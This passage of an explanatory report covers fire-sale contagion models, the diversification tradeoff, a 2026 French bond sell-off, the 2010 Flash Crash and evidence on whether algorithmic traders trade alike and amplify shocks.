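- M is a table with a row for each bank and a column for each asset, and each entry is the fraction of that bank's portfolio in that asset. M F₁ is therefore each bank's first percentage loss.
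- B contains each bank's ratio of debt to equity, and A contains its total assets. Multiplying by both gives the dollars that each bank sells.
- M′ is the table M with its rows and columns swapped. It adds up the banks' sales asset by asset.
- L contains the price change that one dollar of sales causes in each asset.
- The last M turns the new price changes into R₂, each bank's second percentage loss.

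The model assumes that a bank sells some of each asset in proportion to its holdings. Fund A in the example instead sold only shares. Greenwood and colleagues also tried a version in which banks start with the assets that are easiest to sell.

The banks' total second-round dollar losses, divided by their total equity, measure how fragile the whole group is. Each bank's contribution is the product of its size, leverage, first loss and "connectedness", which is high when the bank owns hard-to-sell assets that other banks also hold in large amounts. A small bank with heavy debts may be very vulnerable to other banks' sales yet pose little danger to them. Giving emergency capital to the weakest banks may therefore protect the system less than giving it to the banks whose sales would hurt others most.

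Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks' holdings of government bonds during the debt crisis of 2010 and 2011. Share prices tended to fall further at banks the model rated as more vulnerable. This is limited support for the model, because holding many bonds from troubled governments would have worried a bank's shareholders even if no other bank had sold any. In their simulations, merging the most exposed banks did little good, but modest injections of capital into the most dangerous banks cut the expected damage by more than half.

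### When losses stay contained and when they spread

Greenwood and colleagues mainly studied a single round of sales. In *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012) studied when repeated rounds of sales die out and when they bring down much of the system. They simulated 10,000 banks and 10,000 assets, with random links between them. Each bank's investments were worth 20 times its equity and were split evenly among the assets it owned. A bank sold nothing until its losses exceeded its equity, and then it sold everything. Selling 10% of an asset lowered its price by 10%. Each simulation began with a 35% fall in the price of one random asset. They counted a cascade as systemic if more than 5% of the banks failed.

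The results depended on how many assets the average bank owned. When banks owned very few, their portfolios hardly overlapped, so failures stayed within small clusters. In the model, the lower threshold for failures to spread further is an average of 1/√n assets per bank, where n is the number of banks per asset. This equals one asset per bank when there are as many banks as assets.

Banks that owned many assets could absorb the shock. A bank with investments of 20 times its equity, split evenly among k assets, loses 20 × 35% / k of its equity when one asset falls by 35%. With six assets it loses 117% and fails, but with eight it loses 88% and survives. Well-diversified banks also own a smaller share of each asset, so a failure has less effect on prices. Cascades occurred between the two thresholds, where portfolios overlapped enough to pass on losses but were too concentrated to withstand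 them.

Caccioli and colleagues call the system just below the upper threshold "robust yet fragile". Almost every shock died out quickly, but in the rare runs when one spread, nearly all the banks failed. A regulator could learn very little about the safety of such a system from a long period without a crisis.

For any given level of diversification, there was a critical leverage below which no systemic cascade occurred and above which the chance of a cascade rose. More diversified banks could borrow more before they reached this level. The spread of failures is a branching process. If each failed bank causes fewer than one further failure on average, the failures die out, and if it causes more than one, they may continue until few banks are left. The feedback multiplier for portfolio insurance works in much the same way, with rounds of selling in place of failures.

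Adding more banks per asset, which the paper calls crowding, sometimes made the system safer because the banks in the model own the entire supply of each asset, so more owners means a smaller holding for each. The crowding in August 2007 was different because the funds' combined positions were growing relative to what other traders could absorb. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a popular trade to become safer as more funds adopt it.

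### Selling only when a limit is breached

The models differ most in when they assume that firms sell. In some, banks stay passive until they are insolvent, while in others they sell part of their holdings as losses mount, according to the review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025). Caccioli and colleagues acknowledge that the quantitative funds of August 2007 mostly sold while they were still solvent, so a model in which firms sell only once they are bankrupt would have missed the episode. Assuming instead that firms restore their usual leverage after every loss probably produces too many sales. In *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, Cont and Schaanning (2017) accept that large banks keep their leverage fairly stable over the medium term, but see no clear reason why a bank would pay the high cost of doing so in the middle of a crisis.

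In their model a bank sells only when a loss pushes it over a limit, such as a legal maximum for leverage. The table applies both rules to fund A, which starts with $100 million in assets and $10 million in equity. The assumed limit under the second rule is 15 to 1, and the fund is assumed to sell just enough to get back to it.

| Fall in asset prices | Equity left ($ million) | Sales to restore 10 to 1 ($ million) | Sales to return to a limit of 15 to 1 ($ million) |
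|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2% | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 4% | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| 6% | 4 | 54 | 34 |
| 8% | 2 | 72 | 62 |

Under the first rule, a fund sells $9 million of assets for each 1% fall in prices. Under the second, it sells nothing until prices have fallen about 3.6%, and then sells $14 million for each further 1%. A market full of funds with limits like the second can look calm through several small shocks and then fall sharply after one that is only slightly larger.

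Cont and Schaanning applied their model to European Union banks and found this kind of tipping point at losses that were large but not extreme. Beyond it, fire sales accounted for more than 35% of the banks' total losses and used up 20% to 40% of their combined equity. Under moderate shocks, most of the banks that failed were still solvent but had run out of assets they could sell. Many banks were also exposed to mortgages in countries where they had made no loans, because losses on those mortgages forced other banks to sell bonds that the first group also held.

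### Diversified firms that are all the same

The quantitative funds were well diversified by ordinary standards, with hundreds of positions each, but they had diversified in the same way. The economist Wolf Wagner argued in 2010 that when every bank spreads its investments widely, they become more alike and more likely to fail together. Nicholas Beale and colleagues developed a similar argument in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011).

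To illustrate the conflict, suppose there are two banks and two assets, and each bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its investments. In any year, each asset independently has a 10% chance of falling by 15% and a 2% chance of falling by 40%. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, either kind of fall makes it fail, so each bank has a 12% chance of failing and the chance that both fail is 12% × 12%, or about 1.4%.

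If both banks instead split their money equally between the two assets, a 15% fall in one asset costs each bank only 7.5%, and both survive. They fail only if one asset falls by 40% or both fall by 15%. The probability of this is about 5%, less than half of each bank's original risk of failure. But because the banks now hold identical portfolios, if one fails, so does the other, and the chance of a double failure rises from 1.4% to 5%.

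Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than to lose one. A single failure may do little harm if the surviving bank can take over the failed bank's customers, but the failure of both may do a great deal. A regulator might then prefer that the banks hold different portfolios, even though each bank's managers and shareholders would be right to want the mixed one.

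This is compatible with the finding of Caccioli and colleagues that highly diversified banks are safe, because the two results concern different shocks. Their simulations began with trouble in one asset or one bank, which broad diversification protects against very well. It offers much less protection when the shock is big enough to threaten the mixed portfolio, or when a large holder of that portfolio has to sell it. Khandani and Lo think something close to the second case happened in 2007. With more than two assets, banks can reduce the conflict by diversifying in different ways.

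### Assumed prices, assumed rules and absent buyers

All of these models depend heavily on the assumed market impact. Greenwood and colleagues assume that twice the sales cause twice the price fall. Caccioli and colleagues note that in normal trading the effect grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the amount sold. They used a steeper rule because an order book has no time to refill during a fire sale. That is reasonable, but economists have few fire sales from which to measure the slope, and their estimates of the insurers' effect on prices in 1987 differed widely. Cont and Schaanning found that treating all assets as equally easy to sell seriously distorted the estimated losses.

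The rules for selling are assumptions too. Real managers can negotiate with their lenders, raise new capital, wait, or sell early because they expect others to sell. A manager who foresees a fire sale may hold cash to profit from it.

The models largely leave out buyers. They represent everyone who might buy with a single number for market impact, which usually stays the same however cheap the asset becomes. Greenwood and colleagues justify this by assuming that outside investors have limited money and other uses for it. That may be roughly true over a few hours or days. But prices jumped back on August 10, 2007, and Khandani and Lo thought that new investors might have arrived to buy what the funds had sold. A model in which prices can only fall cannot show how long a fire sale lasts or how much of the loss is temporary.

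The models also require data on each institution's holdings. Supervisors collect this data from banks, and some of it is public, but hedge funds' positions are mostly secret. The models therefore work best for the most closely supervised institutions.

### French government bonds in 2026

A similar chain of events occurred in autumn 2026 in French government bonds, a market that is normally far larger and steadier than the market for any single share. For almost three years, many hedge funds in London had been buying these bonds with money borrowed in the repo market, where the bonds serve as security for short-term loans. The bonds paid slightly more interest than the loans cost, and with enough borrowing the difference became a large profit.

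李 traces the trade's collapse in *所有人都崩溃了”......百名交易员，同一笔交易，两度爆仓！*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. On October 1 the French government presented a budget that the country's fiscal watchdog criticized as too optimistic, and bond prices fell. Lenders wanted more collateral because the bonds were worth less, so funds sold bonds to reduce their loans, which lowered prices again. Within days, the interest rate on ten-year French bonds was 1.54 percentage points above the German rate, the widest gap since 2011. The French rate passed 5% for the first time since 2002.

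Several details resemble August 2007. One portfolio manager told the site that the first forced sales came from a different bet, on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and that losses on it led funds to cut their other leveraged positions. Many of the same traders had also lost heavily in March, when conflict in the Middle East unsettled bond markets, and some had then rebuilt almost the same positions. One senior trader estimated that nearly a hundred people had lost their jobs over the trade.

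It is harder to say how much of the fall came from amplification. An investment chief at Fidelity International estimated that hedge funds' trading explained about half of the recent movement in the gap between French and German rates. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) more cautiously cites market intelligence that hedge funds' deleveraging contributed to the rise in French rates, and it also points to fiscal and political uncertainty in France. Investors had good reasons to value French bonds less, so the price would have dropped even without forced selling.

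The damage to the wider system was small. The Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets, including British government bonds, and the French market for short-term loans stayed largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. Because lenders kept lending, funds that could post the extra collateral demanded did not have to close their positions all at once.

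There is no evidence that learned trading systems caused the selling. Hedgeweek's *European rates trades hit hedge funds as inflation and political risk bite* attributes the year's losses on popular European bond trades to oil prices, unexpected interest rate rises and politics. In the accounts of October's losses, the traders were people who had chosen the same trade.

British officials worry about the same combination of borrowing and similar positions in their own market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) reported that hedge funds' leveraged activity in the repo market for British government bonds reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025. A small number of mostly American-managed funds accounted for most of it, and they had to renew their loans very often. By November 2026 such borrowing had fallen somewhat since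 July, but the Bank of England still considered hedge funds' leverage high by historical standards.

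## May 2010: the Flash Crash and the withdrawal of liquidity

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and then regained much of the loss before the close. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the crash briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Many of the usual buyers stopped buying within the same few minutes, whereas most models of fire sales assume that buyers stay as willing to buy in a crisis as before it. Economists still disagree about why these buyers stopped.

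The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

### A large order in a nervous market

Share prices had been falling all day, largely because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%. Liquidity had also shrunk in the E-mini, a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract, where waiting buy orders had dropped from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

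At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. The staff report did not name the company, but news outlets widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly this completed the order.

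High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs simultaneously sold shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which passed the selling on to the stock market as index arbitrage had in 1987. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the high-frequency traders had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these aggressively, meaning they accepted bids already in the order book instead of waiting for a better price. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

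High-frequency traders then bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which the staff report compared to passing a hot potato. In the 15 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

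At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent chains of stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. Prices stabilized after the reopening and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

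The quick recovery is strong evidence of amplification, because the bad news from Europe had not gone away.

### How a rule based on volume can speed itself up

The fund's rule was based on the assumption that high trading volume meant the market could absorb more sales. That is often reasonable, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. If the fund sells one contract and high-frequency traders resell it four times before a longer-term investor keeps it, the market records five trades, although only one contract has found a lasting buyer. The algorithm responds to the higher volume by selling faster in the next minute, which gives the high-frequency traders more contracts to pass around.

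A simple model shows how strong this loop can become. Let O be the contracts traded each minute for reasons unrelated to the fund, and let h be the number of times traders resell each contract that the fund sells. If volume settles at a steady level V, the fund sells 0.09·V contracts a minute, and each of them produces 1 + h trades:

V = O + 0.09 × (1 + h) × V

V = O / [1 − 0.09 × (1 + h)]

This has the same form as the feedback multiplier for portfolio insurance, with k = 0.09 × (1 + h). The table uses an assumed value of 6,000 for O, close to the average volume per minute on the three days before the crash.

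| Resales of each contract (h) | Market volume per minute | Fund's sales per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,593 | 593 | 126 |
| 4 | 10,909 | 982 | 76 |
| 8 | 31,579 | 2,842 | 26 |
| 9 | 60,000 | 5,400 | 14 |

With eleven or more resales, k exceeds 1 and volume never settles. The fund actually finished selling in about 20 minutes. In another large sale within the previous 12 months, it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that also accounted for price and time.

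*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes the same loop, in which hot-potato trading sped up the fund's sales. Nobody has measured how much of the speed came from the loop. Volume was already high on May 6 because investors were frightened, and a 9% rule would have sold quickly in such a market even without any reselling.

### Separate limits and a joint withdrawal

The staffs of the two regulators interviewed trading firms about what they did when prices dropped. Many had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move so that a person could check what was happening. Some worried that their price data were wrong. Others feared that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, leaving them with unbalanced holdings. Firms also had limits on losses and positions. Some said they feared a "cataclysmic event" they did not yet know about. After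 the pause, some firms resumed with lower bids or smaller orders, while others stopped trading.

These precautions are sensible for one firm but can empty the order book when many firms take them at the same time. Suppose 20 market makers each bid for 500 shares of a company, and each stops bidding if the price falls by more than its own limit within five minutes. If the limits are 1%, 2%, and so on up to 20%, a fall of just over 4% removes four firms and leaves bids for 8,000 shares. If all 20 limits lie between 2% and 4%, the same fall removes every bid.

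The fall may not have to reach 4% by itself. A drop of 2.5% removes the most cautious firms, so the next sale moves the price more and may push it past the other firms' limits. This is herding in the loose sense, and as with other risk rules, the correlation between the firms' decisions on ordinary days would give little warning of it.

The effects were most extreme in individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. Some market makers met their duty to post prices by using stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent or an offer to sell at $100,000, at which they never expected to trade. Once the serious bids had gone, some customers' orders reached these quotes. Many were small investors' stop-loss orders, which the falling prices had triggered. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at around $40, briefly sold for a cent.

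Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that were made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, and no major bank or fund failed. The crash therefore severely distorted prices but did little lasting damage to the financial system, although investors had to bear their losses on trades that fell short of the 60% threshold.

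### Who bought and sold as prices fell

The most detailed evidence on traders' behavior comes from *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had CFTC records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including which account bought and which sold. They classified an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it traded regularly but kept its holdings very small relative to its volume. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

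"Fundamental" buyers and sellers were accounts whose net purchases or sales over a day were at least 15% of their own trading volume. They were probably institutions with longer horizons. Most of the remaining volume came from "opportunistic" traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs.

| Type of account | Accounts active on May 6 | Share of volume, May 3–5 | Share of volume, May 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
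| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

While prices were falling, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups handled more than 40% of trading on normal days, but they resold quickly and had never shown any willingness to hold a position large enough to absorb the imbalance. Opportunistic traders took on most of it.

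Kirilenko and colleagues also compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. In normal trading, when the price fell by one tick (the smallest possible change), the market makers bought about 15 contracts in the same second, while the high-frequency traders sold about 31. During the crash, the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change significantly. The market makers' purchases in the same second dropped to about one contract, and they tended to sell in the second after a fall.

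This is evidence that the fastest programs did not suddenly change their behavior, contrary to the popular account. But their usual behavior may have done more damage in a thin market. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all aggressive sales at the best bid, but 55% of those among the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. This suggests that they are good at selling to slower traders who have not yet lowered their bids. On a calm day this costs the slower traders a fraction of a tick, but when the order book is almost empty, the next bid may be much lower and their loss much larger.

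Thirteen minutes of falling prices give a statistical test little power to detect a change in behavior, and the records contain only completed trades, so they can't show which firms canceled their bids, or when. The results do fit the view that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, since they were net buyers in its early minutes, and did not absorb the selling either.

### Was the large order the cause?

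Waddell & Reed and the CME both disputed the importance of the 75,000 contracts. The company argued that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during that hour and that its order was about 1% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The 1% figure is not very informative, because most of that volume came from traders who bought and sold repeatedly. The fund's sales were very large compared with the 34,000-contract imbalance during the price decline.

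The CME's better argument was that the fund made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, at roughly two and a half times that pace, while the market rose. The order's size and speed therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, likewise saw "no one culprit" and noted that liquidity was drying up before the large sale began (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

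Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) included the Flash Crash, along with October 1987, among market falls linked to very large orders. Their market impact formula accounts for about half of the 1987 decline, but it predicts a fall of less than 1% for the fund's sale, while the E-mini dropped by more than 5%. The formula assumes that a seller trades at a normal pace for an order of that size, so the fund's haste may explain some of the gap.

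Nanex, a company that sells market data, went further and argued that the fund never sold aggressively and only posted offers for others to accept. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that about half of its orders were aggressive and the rest were posted offers.

The main explanation in *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) is that a breakdown in arbitrage between trading venues left the seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. Normally, when someone sells heavily in one venue, arbitrageurs buy there and resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other venues. When arbitrageurs stop, only local buyers can absorb the same order, so the price has to fall further.

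*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same asset began to differ unusually across venues seconds before they plunged. This happened between the E-mini and SPY, and in the 31 S&P 500 shares that crashed most. For example, the price of 3M on the BATS exchange moved away from its price elsewhere just before the steep drop. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

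The timing is consistent with broken arbitrage being the cause, but doesn't establish it. Arbitrageurs may have stopped for the same reasons as market makers, in which case the price differences were an early symptom of the general withdrawal. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Their account also has to explain why opportunistic traders bought so many futures as prices fell, probably while selling shares. Arbitrage may have worked for most of the 13 minutes and failed near the end.

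### The spoofing case

In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the market on May 6 and many other days. The charges included spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. A large block of false sell orders can lead other traders, and programs that read the order book, to predict that the price will fall.

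The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million in the book for more than two hours on May 6, always a few ticks above the best price. At times these made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

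The guilty plea established that he had broken the law, but it did not settle whether he had caused the crash. Prosecutors argued that his orders added to an imbalance between buyers and sellers, which is plausible because market makers who see heavy supply may lower their bids. However, he canceled the orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when nothing unusual happened. While he was fighting extradition, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* noted that even a new study of the episode left readers with only theories about its cause.

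The competing explanations are partly compatible. False orders may have helped thin the market during the day, a large sale may have used up the remaining bids, and broken arbitrage may have kept buyers in other venues from supporting prices. All of these explanations require that liquidity was already low or about to disappear, but they differ on what removed it. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much of the fall each factor caused.

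### October 15, 2014: a similar move without a large order

The market for US government bonds had a comparable episode four years later. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of October 15, 2014, the interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Bond prices rise when rates fall, so prices jumped and then dropped. Moves of that size were extremely rare in that market, which was then perhaps the most liquid in the world.

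Five American agencies investigated and published a joint staff report in July 2015. The staffs found that the quantity of orders in the book had dropped sharply before the 12 minutes of turmoil and that trading then became very heavy. Weak retail sales figures had pushed rates down an hour earlier, at 8:30, but the staffs found no news or single large order that could explain the turmoil.

Banks protected themselves mainly by widening the gap between their bids and offers. High-speed trading firms, which accounted for more than half of the volume, kept this gap narrow but protected themselves by offering to trade much smaller amounts. As a group, these firms also bought aggressively while prices were rising and sold aggressively while they were falling, much as high-frequency traders had traded in the direction of price moves in the E-mini.

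The Treasury episode is evidence against the view that a flash crash needs one careless seller. The staffs could describe the loss of liquidity in detail, but they could not identify what had set off the price move. The episode was milder than the events of May 2010, since trading continued throughout and prices never came near the absurd levels of the stub quotes.

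## Trading records: do algorithms trade alike, and does it amplify shocks?

Crashes are a biased sample for judging automated traders because they include only cases where prices went wrong. Trading records from ordinary months also include days when programs traded alike and no crash followed. The best of these records date from 2003 to 2012, so they are evidence about earlier algorithms, not today's learned trading systems. They show fairly consistently that automated traders acted more alike than the people or banks they were compared with, but the evidence that this made prices worse is much weaker.

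### Computers and people in the currency market

In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) used unusually detailed data from EBS, an electronic platform on which banks and some hedge funds trade currencies. The data cover trading between the euro, the dollar and the yen from late 2003, when computers were new to the platform, to the end of 2007. They break down each minute's trading volume by whether the maker, who posts a price, and the taker, who accepts it, were people or computers. By the end of 2007, computers were on at least one side of nearly 60% of euro–dollar and dollar–yen trading and about 80% of euro–yen trading.

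The data did not show anyone's strategy, so Chaboud and colleagues inferred similarity from who traded with whom. Two programs that both want to buy euros can't trade with each other. If every computer used the same strategy at the same speed, computers would trade only with people. The measure compares two ratios:

R = (HC / CC) ÷ (HH / CH)

Each pair of letters is a trading volume, with the maker first and the taker second, so HC is the volume traded when a computer accepted a person's price. If makers and takers meet at random, R is 1. An R above 1 means that computers trade with each other less than they would at random.

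The table applies this measure to the average shares of volume for September to November 2007 given in a 2009 version of *Rise of the Machines*.

| Currency pair | Computer-to-computer share expected by chance | Actual share | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro–dollar | 9.7% | 8.3% | 1.35 |
| Dollar–yen | 11.2% | 10.5% | 1.15 |
| Euro–yen | 24.9% | 22.3% | 1.56 |

Over the whole period, R was above 1 on more than 95% of days for all three pairs. But the effect was modest. In these three months, computers traded with each other 6% to 14% less than chance would predict. R doesn't measure how correlated traders' decisions are, so it can't be used to calculate an effective number of traders.

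Chaboud and colleagues also acknowledge that a high R could mean that people, rather than computers, were acting alike, since whenever computers trade with each other less than chance predicts, people must do so too. They consider this less likely because market participants told them that early programs used only a few strategies, and because R was highest for euro–yen, the pair best suited to one of the most popular of them.

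That strategy was triangular arbitrage. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 115 yen, a euro should cost 161 yen. If someone is still bidding 161.1 yen, a program can buy a euro with dollars, sell it for yen and change the yen back into dollars at a profit of about 0.06%. Every program that detects the error sends the same orders, and those orders remove it. Opportunities to earn at least 0.01% in this way existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but 0.03% of the time by 2007. A statistical analysis that controlled for volume and volatility found that algorithmic trading had reduced these opportunities, and that it reduced them more when the programs' trades were more correlated. Similar trading clearly made prices more accurate here, although slower traders lost money when computers accepted their outdated prices.

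The study also tested whether each price change helped predict the next, because such predictability is a sign that prices are temporarily wrong. More algorithmic trading reduced this predictability, but the correlation between programs had no significant effect.

### Volatility on average and on one bad day

The 2009 version of the study tested whether algorithmic trading made exchange rates more volatile. A simple comparison suggested that it did, but algorithms may trade more on days that are already volatile. Chaboud and colleagues therefore predicted the amount of algorithmic trading from the share of trading floors equipped for it. Equipping a floor takes months, so that share can't respond to one day's volatility.

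With this correction, the estimated effect changed sign, and more computer trading was associated with slightly lower volatility, though most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the euro–dollar rate, a typical monthly rise in computer participation would have lowered annual volatility from about 6.8% to 6.7%. The test is not very powerful, because the data on trading floors changed only once a month and covered two years. It makes a large harmful effect on ordinary days unlikely but does not rule out harm on rare days.

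On August 16, 2007, a week after the quantitative funds' losses on American shares, many investors who had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy higher-paying currencies rushed to repay their loans. The yen jumped against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at about noon in New York. Both times, computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, mostly to people. People initiated more trades than computers did, but their purchases and sales nearly canceled out. In the afternoon they began buying dollars, and the yen gave back part of its gain.

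The partial reversal suggests that the computers' joint selling pushed the price too far. But in October 1998, years before EBS allowed algorithmic trading, the yen rose about 7% in one day as the same kind of trade collapsed. The crowded position seems to have mattered more than whether software or people closed it. The published paper says that correlation did not damage the market "at least not on average", but that average covers two years of data, so one sharp move barely changes it.

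### Whether the shared orders carried information

The EBS data distinguished computers from people but did not identify individual computers. British regulators' transaction reports identify the firm behind each trade. *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, by Benos, Brugler and colleagues, used these reports to compare individual high-frequency trading firms with investment banks. According to discussion slides of the same title by the economist Billio (2015), the data covered the 20 largest companies in the FTSE 100 share index from September to December 2012.

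The high-frequency firms' orders, holdings and trading volumes moved together significantly more than the banks' did. Benos and colleagues then ran the usual test for amplification by checking whether prices moved back after the firms had bought or sold together. The price effects were permanent, so they concluded that the firms' similar trading was based on information and did not generally push prices away from fair value.

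The comparison with banks can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of having a different business. High-frequency firms tend to use a few similar strategies for their own profit, whereas banks also trade for customers who want different things, so banks' orders would probably be more varied even if every bank were fully automated. The sample also contains no market crash, so it can't show whether joint trading still carries information when firms sell because they have reached their loss limits.

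### A new exchange as a natural experiment

*High frequency trading and comovement in financial markets* (Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putnins, 2019) examines what happens to a market when high-frequency trading arrives, which neither of these studies shows. It uses the launch of Chi-X, an electronic trading venue that advertised itself as up to ten times faster than Europe's main exchanges. Between 2007 and 2009, Chi-X began trading different groups of shares on different dates. If Chi-X adds German shares in one month and Spanish shares much later, the change in the German shares relative to the Spanish ones estimates its effect. The comparison removes the effect of Europe-wide news, which matters because the period includes the 2008 financial crisis.

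The study used 1,311 shares from 12 countries. It measured comovement by how much of a share's daily price variation the national market could explain, which was 41% on average. A rise of one standard deviation in high-frequency trading increased this by about 7 percentage points, and increased the comovement of liquidity by 9.5 points from an average of 23%. Shares therefore became more likely to rise and fall together, and to become hard to trade at the same times.

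Part of the increase is harmless. If a small company's share price takes two days to respond to news about the whole economy, it appears to move independently of the market on the first day. Faster trading removes the delay without making the company any riskier. Malceniece and colleagues estimated how much of the increase in price comovement came from each of several causes:

- Faster spread of market-wide news accounted for 35%.
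- Better liquidity, which may attract large investors who trade many shares together, accounted for 9%.
- The other 56% remained after they had subtracted the first two.

They attribute most of the remainder to high-frequency traders' correlated strategies. That is plausible, but they did not observe the strategies, and the remainder would also include any other cause they did not measure. They also inferred the amount of high-frequency trading from the ratio of order messages to trading volume. Chi-X changed more than the speed of trading. For example, it split trading among more venues. The study controls for this and several other differences, but may have missed some.

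High-frequency trading also narrowed the gap between bids and asks by nearly half, which is a large benefit. It was estimated to increase volatility, but the effect was only marginally significant. Its effect on price comovement was not significant for the most-traded third of shares, which is the type the British study covered, so the two results are compatible. Shares can also move together and still all be fairly priced, so comovement is not the same as amplification. Comovement most clearly harms investors who own many shares to spread their risk, since this protects them less when the shares move together.

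### Extreme moves in one share and in many

High-frequency traders' effect on a market may depend on how many prices are moving at once. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied sudden large price moves in American shares in 2008 and 2009. They found that high-frequency traders on average supplied liquidity during these moves, buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. They found little evidence that high-frequency traders had caused the moves. An earlier draft had drawn a reassuring conclusion about high-frequency traders' role in unstable markets, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. The published version added that when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders took more liquidity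 than they supplied.

A likely explanation is that a firm's risk is greater when the shares it trades move together. Suppose a firm makes markets in 25 shares, and its position in each typically gains or loses $10,000 during a turbulent few minutes. If the shares move independently, most of the gains and losses offset each other, and the firm's total typically swings by √25 × $10,000, or $50,000. If they all move together, it swings by $250,000. A firm with a loss limit of $100,000 can therefore safely keep buying when one share falls, but may have to stop buying or sell what it holds when all 25 fall.

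Joint falls are also more dangerous for the financial system, because they can force many leveraged funds with overlapping portfolios to sell at once. If high-frequency traders switch from supplying liquidity to using it at that moment, the funds lose some of their usual buyers and must compete with those same traders for the buyers who remain. A regulator who looked only at the average extreme move would conclude that high-frequency traders stabilize the market.

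But taking liquidity doesn't necessarily make prices less accurate. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. The exception that Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that traders who are an important source of liquidity can start taking it in a broad fall, but not that this makes prices overshoot.

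### Crashes that last less than a second

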